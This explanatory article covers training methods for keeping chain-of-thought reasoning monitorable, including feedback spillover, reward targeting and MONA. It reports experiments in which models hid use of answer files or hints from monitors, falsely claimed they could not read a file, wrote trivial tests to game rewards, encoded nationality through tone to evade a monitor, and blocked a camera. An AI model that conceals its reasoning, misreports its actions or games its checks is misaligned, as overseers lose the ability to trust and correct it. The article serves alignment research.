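Developers sometimes try to keep part of the final reward from reaching certain steps, rather than passing it on more precisely. They do this mainly with the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

### Why shield the reasoning

A monitor, usually another language model, can read a chain of thought for signs of misbehavior that the answer doesn't reveal. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. But it only works while the reasoning reflects what the model does. OpenAI researchers showed in 2025 that if training penalizes reasoning that looks bad, a model may keep misbehaving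 but stop writing about it. They proposed that monitors used in training should see only the output.

Companies have found that rule hard to follow. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI has had similar accidents, and its analysis, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

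Drori and colleagues (2025) showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that a penalty can change the reasoning even when it is applied only to the answer. They call this *feedback spillover*.

### Two routes and two remedies

Let x be the prompt, z the chain of thought and y the answer. The policy gradient then has one part for each piece of text:

g_z = ∇ log π(z | x) and g_y = ∇ log π(y | x, z).

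If the reward is a task reward minus a penalty that depends only on the answer, the REINFORCE update is

Δθ = α · (r_task − r_pen) · (g_z + g_y).

Suppose the penalty applies when the answer mentions a file that the model shouldn't have read. It can reach the reasoning in two ways:

- **Through shared parameters.** The term −r_pen · g_y makes such answers less likely. The same network writes the reasoning, so an update that makes a word rarer in answers can make it rarer everywhere.
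- **Through the reasoning's influence on the answer.** The term −r_pen · g_z discourages whatever reasoning came before a penalized answer. If the reasoning mentions the file, the answer is more likely to mention it as well.

The second route isn't a credit assignment error, because leaving the file out of the reasoning really does raise the expected reward. Suppose the model reads the file in every attempt, always solves the task for a reward of 1, and loses 1 if its answer mentions the file. The answer mentions the file 60% of the time when the reasoning does, and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The expected reward is then 0.4 when the reasoning mentions the file and 0.9 when it doesn't, a difference of 0.5.

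Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each route. The first uses two models, one to write the reasoning and one to write the answer, so they share no parameters. The second, *reward targeting*, removes the penalty from the reasoning's part of the update:

Δθ = α · [r_task · g_z + (r_task − r_pen) · g_y].

In the example, reasoning would then earn 1 whether or not it mentions the file, so training would not favor either kind. Each remedy blocks only one of the two routes. With two models, the penalty still multiplies g_z, and with reward targeting alone, the answer's update still changes the shared network.

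### Three tests of feedback spillover

Drori and colleagues averaged ten runs for each condition in three tasks.

| Task | What the penalty looked for in the output | Effect on the reasoning | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a puzzle whose answer is stored in a file (Qwen3-8B) | The word "verifier" or, in other runs, any mention of reading the file | Mentioned reading the file less often | Spillover gone, reward still high |
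| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial (a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model) | The derivative written out in full | The full derivative disappeared | Mostly restored, same reward |
| Answering questions that come with a hint (Qwen3-4B) | Any mention of the hint | Mentioned the hint much less often | Mentions about as frequent as without a penalty, but reward near 0 |

In the first and third tasks, the researchers randomized the correct answer, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading the file or using the hint. When it succeeded without mentioning either, it must have used one of them without saying so.

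The remedies worked well in the first two tasks but hurt performance in the third, where each one alone also lowered the reward. That reward combines the task reward and the penalty, so a total near 0 could come from wrong answers, correct answers that still admitted using the hint, or a mixture of both.

The polynomial task is different because the unwanted behavior is writing the full derivative. If the derivative isn't in the reasoning, the behavior hasn't occurred, so there is nothing to conceal. The researchers concede this and clarified it in the version for ICLR, a machine learning conference. They now present the task as a case where penalizing the output greatly changed how the model reasoned.

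In an earlier report on the project, *Research note optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the file task for 10,000 episodes solved 93.8% of tasks without a penalty and 82.6% with one. In a run four times as long, it solved 87% with the penalty, and the judge's score for discussing the file in the reasoning fell to 0.05. Early in training, the model wrote openly in its reasoning that the file contained the answer. Later, its reasoning often just worked through the puzzle again. In most attempts, the model wrote in its output that it couldn't read the file, even when it read the file in the same turn.

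In these tasks, the model could leave the file out of its written reasoning with little loss, because copying a number from a file doesn't require any. The experiments therefore don't show that a model can hide reasoning it needs to solve a problem. Small models may also barely distinguish their reasoning from their answers, so spillover could be weaker in larger ones.

Still, a researcher at Redwood Research suspects that something similar affects deployed models. He guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mainly because they don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output, and less because of the accidental exposures. No experiment has isolated this effect in those models.

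Using two models also adds to the cost. In the earlier experiments, it made runs 30% longer.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to repair reasoning that previous training had degraded. Their method rewards a chain of thought if the model's output is more probable after it than after other chains of thought for the same prompt. This reward updates only the reasoning tokens, while a separate term that limits changes in behavior updates only the output tokens.

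They tested the repair on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to pass visible programming tests with faulty code and hide this from a monitor. It raised the share of faulty solutions that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model also cheated in 26.6% of attempts instead of 86.3%. The same model still writes both kinds of token, so training on one kind can still affect the other through shared parameters.

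### MONA: approval in place of later reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, block a different part of the reward. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward and all later ones. MONA credits it with

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The training program cuts each trajectory into single steps and trains on them separately, so no later reward reaches an earlier step.

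This amounts to setting the discount γ to 0. Setting the decay λ to 0 in generalized advantage estimation would have a different effect, because a step's credit would still include the critic's prediction of later reward.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early step sets up a later one to earn reward in an undesired way. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA an agent gains nothing at one step by influencing later situations or rewards. The agent can still gain by making a step look good to the overseer.

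### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of Gemini's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

After about 500 updates, the model from ordinary training repeated one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. It earned less reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether reward from the code reached the test-writing step, so judging each step separately was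 not enough to prevent the exploit.

In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

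MONA scored about 0.4, while ordinary training came close to a perfect score. The ordinarily trained model's summaries almost never triggered the monitor, but they described the same finances more favorably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, that model's performance dropped sharply, while MONA's hardly changed.

Reward targeting trains the reasoning on task success but not on the penalty, while MONA, in the loan task, trains the summary on the monitor's penalty but not on the success of the decision. Neither method rewards the same piece of text both for helping a forbidden strategy succeed and for hiding it.

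That explanation covers only part of the loan result. *MONA three month later* describes a run in which the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. The model still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention nationality, so it rarely tried. If so, concealed reasoning can appear even when the current training run doesn't penalize open reasoning.

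The third experiment used a small grid where an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode once it detected a box in the hole, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents trained to plan further ahead blocked the camera more often. Training with MONA removed this behavior even when it started from a policy that always blocked the camera, so the method can work even after an agent has discovered the exploit.

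The researchers also tried a multi-agent auction, where they expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored such schemes but never settled on one, so there was no exploit for MONA to prevent and the result was inconclusive.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, partly replicated the grid experiment. Heath did not rerun the full training, but used the original team's released results for PPO. In those results, the agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA, which produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with simple learned classifiers. The best run had no exploits, but it showed the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that fails this often may never get far enough to exploit the camera. Most of these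 runs used a single random seed and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million originally.

### When accurate credit strengthens an exploit

In the test-writing task, the original experiment weighted the reward for tests at a tenth of the reward for code. With that weighting, if broad and trivial tests both score 0.9 for quality, and the model's code passes 60% of the broad tests and all of the trivial ones, the total reward is 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 with broad tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 with trivial ones.

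Writing trivial tests is therefore worth 0.40 more. Sampling continuations after the tests would show this difference clearly, while a model trained with equal credit might need more trajectories to learn it. MONA gives both kinds of test 0.09, so it favors neither.

The same measurement that identifies a correct step in a mathematics solution would identify the setup for an exploit here. More accurate credit helps only to the extent that the final judgment is sound, and where it isn't, faster learning may do harm.

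Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this problem in the loan task. They replaced the overseer's approval with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, which is essentially credit from a sampled continuation. The exploit returned. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to that tone in its decision.

For this reason, the researchers rule out approval based on what actually happens after a step, which excludes step labels based on continuations, like Math-Shepherd's. Even an overseer who only predicts outcomes can reintroduce the problem by relying on a better forecaster. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high reward, and give the summary a high price without explaining why.

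One of their theorems has the same implication. If the approval equals the expected later reward under the best possible policy, MONA learns a policy that is optimal for the original reward. That is reassuring if the reward is right, but if it favors an exploit, this approval would teach the exploit. MONA's protection therefore depends on the overseer judging steps by what seems sensible rather than by accurately predicting the reward they lead to.

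### What cutting credit gives up

Agents also learn useful plans by getting credit for distant results. In the earlier example, the agent's success in repairing a program depended on opening the right file 100 steps before the end. With outcome training, the agent can eventually learn which file helps, even if no person knows why. Under MONA, it learns this only if the overseer recognizes the right file when the agent opens it. The overseer also has to judge every step, while an outcome reward needs only one judgment per attempt.

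Farquhar, in *Optimization around Control*, acknowledges that an agent trained this way isn't trained to plan, so developers have to provide foresight another way. In the grid experiment, agents without any approval signal had to plan further ahead to solve the task. Agents with noisier approval also needed a longer planning horizon to perform well.

The loss could be largest for the most capable systems. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because an overseer would not have approved it. But they prove that MONA can outperform imitation. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each step, the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert.

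In the discussion of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, one reader also questioned the safety claim, asking whether a computer-using agent would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. The reply was that a careless overseer might approve a wrong click but could then approve going back, so the agent would probably be inefficient rather than useless.

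The researchers concede that MONA doesn't prevent exploits that fit within one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognized each test and returned the expected output. Shorter steps reduce the opportunity for this but leave more of the planning to the overseer. MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from pursuing a long-term plan for reasons of its own.

A developer can balance capability against the risk of exploits by limiting how many steps back the reward can reach. Longer horizons usually increase both, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns the best possible return of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

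In 2025, they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most exploits. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare, well-disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer didn't trust the monitor to catch them all.
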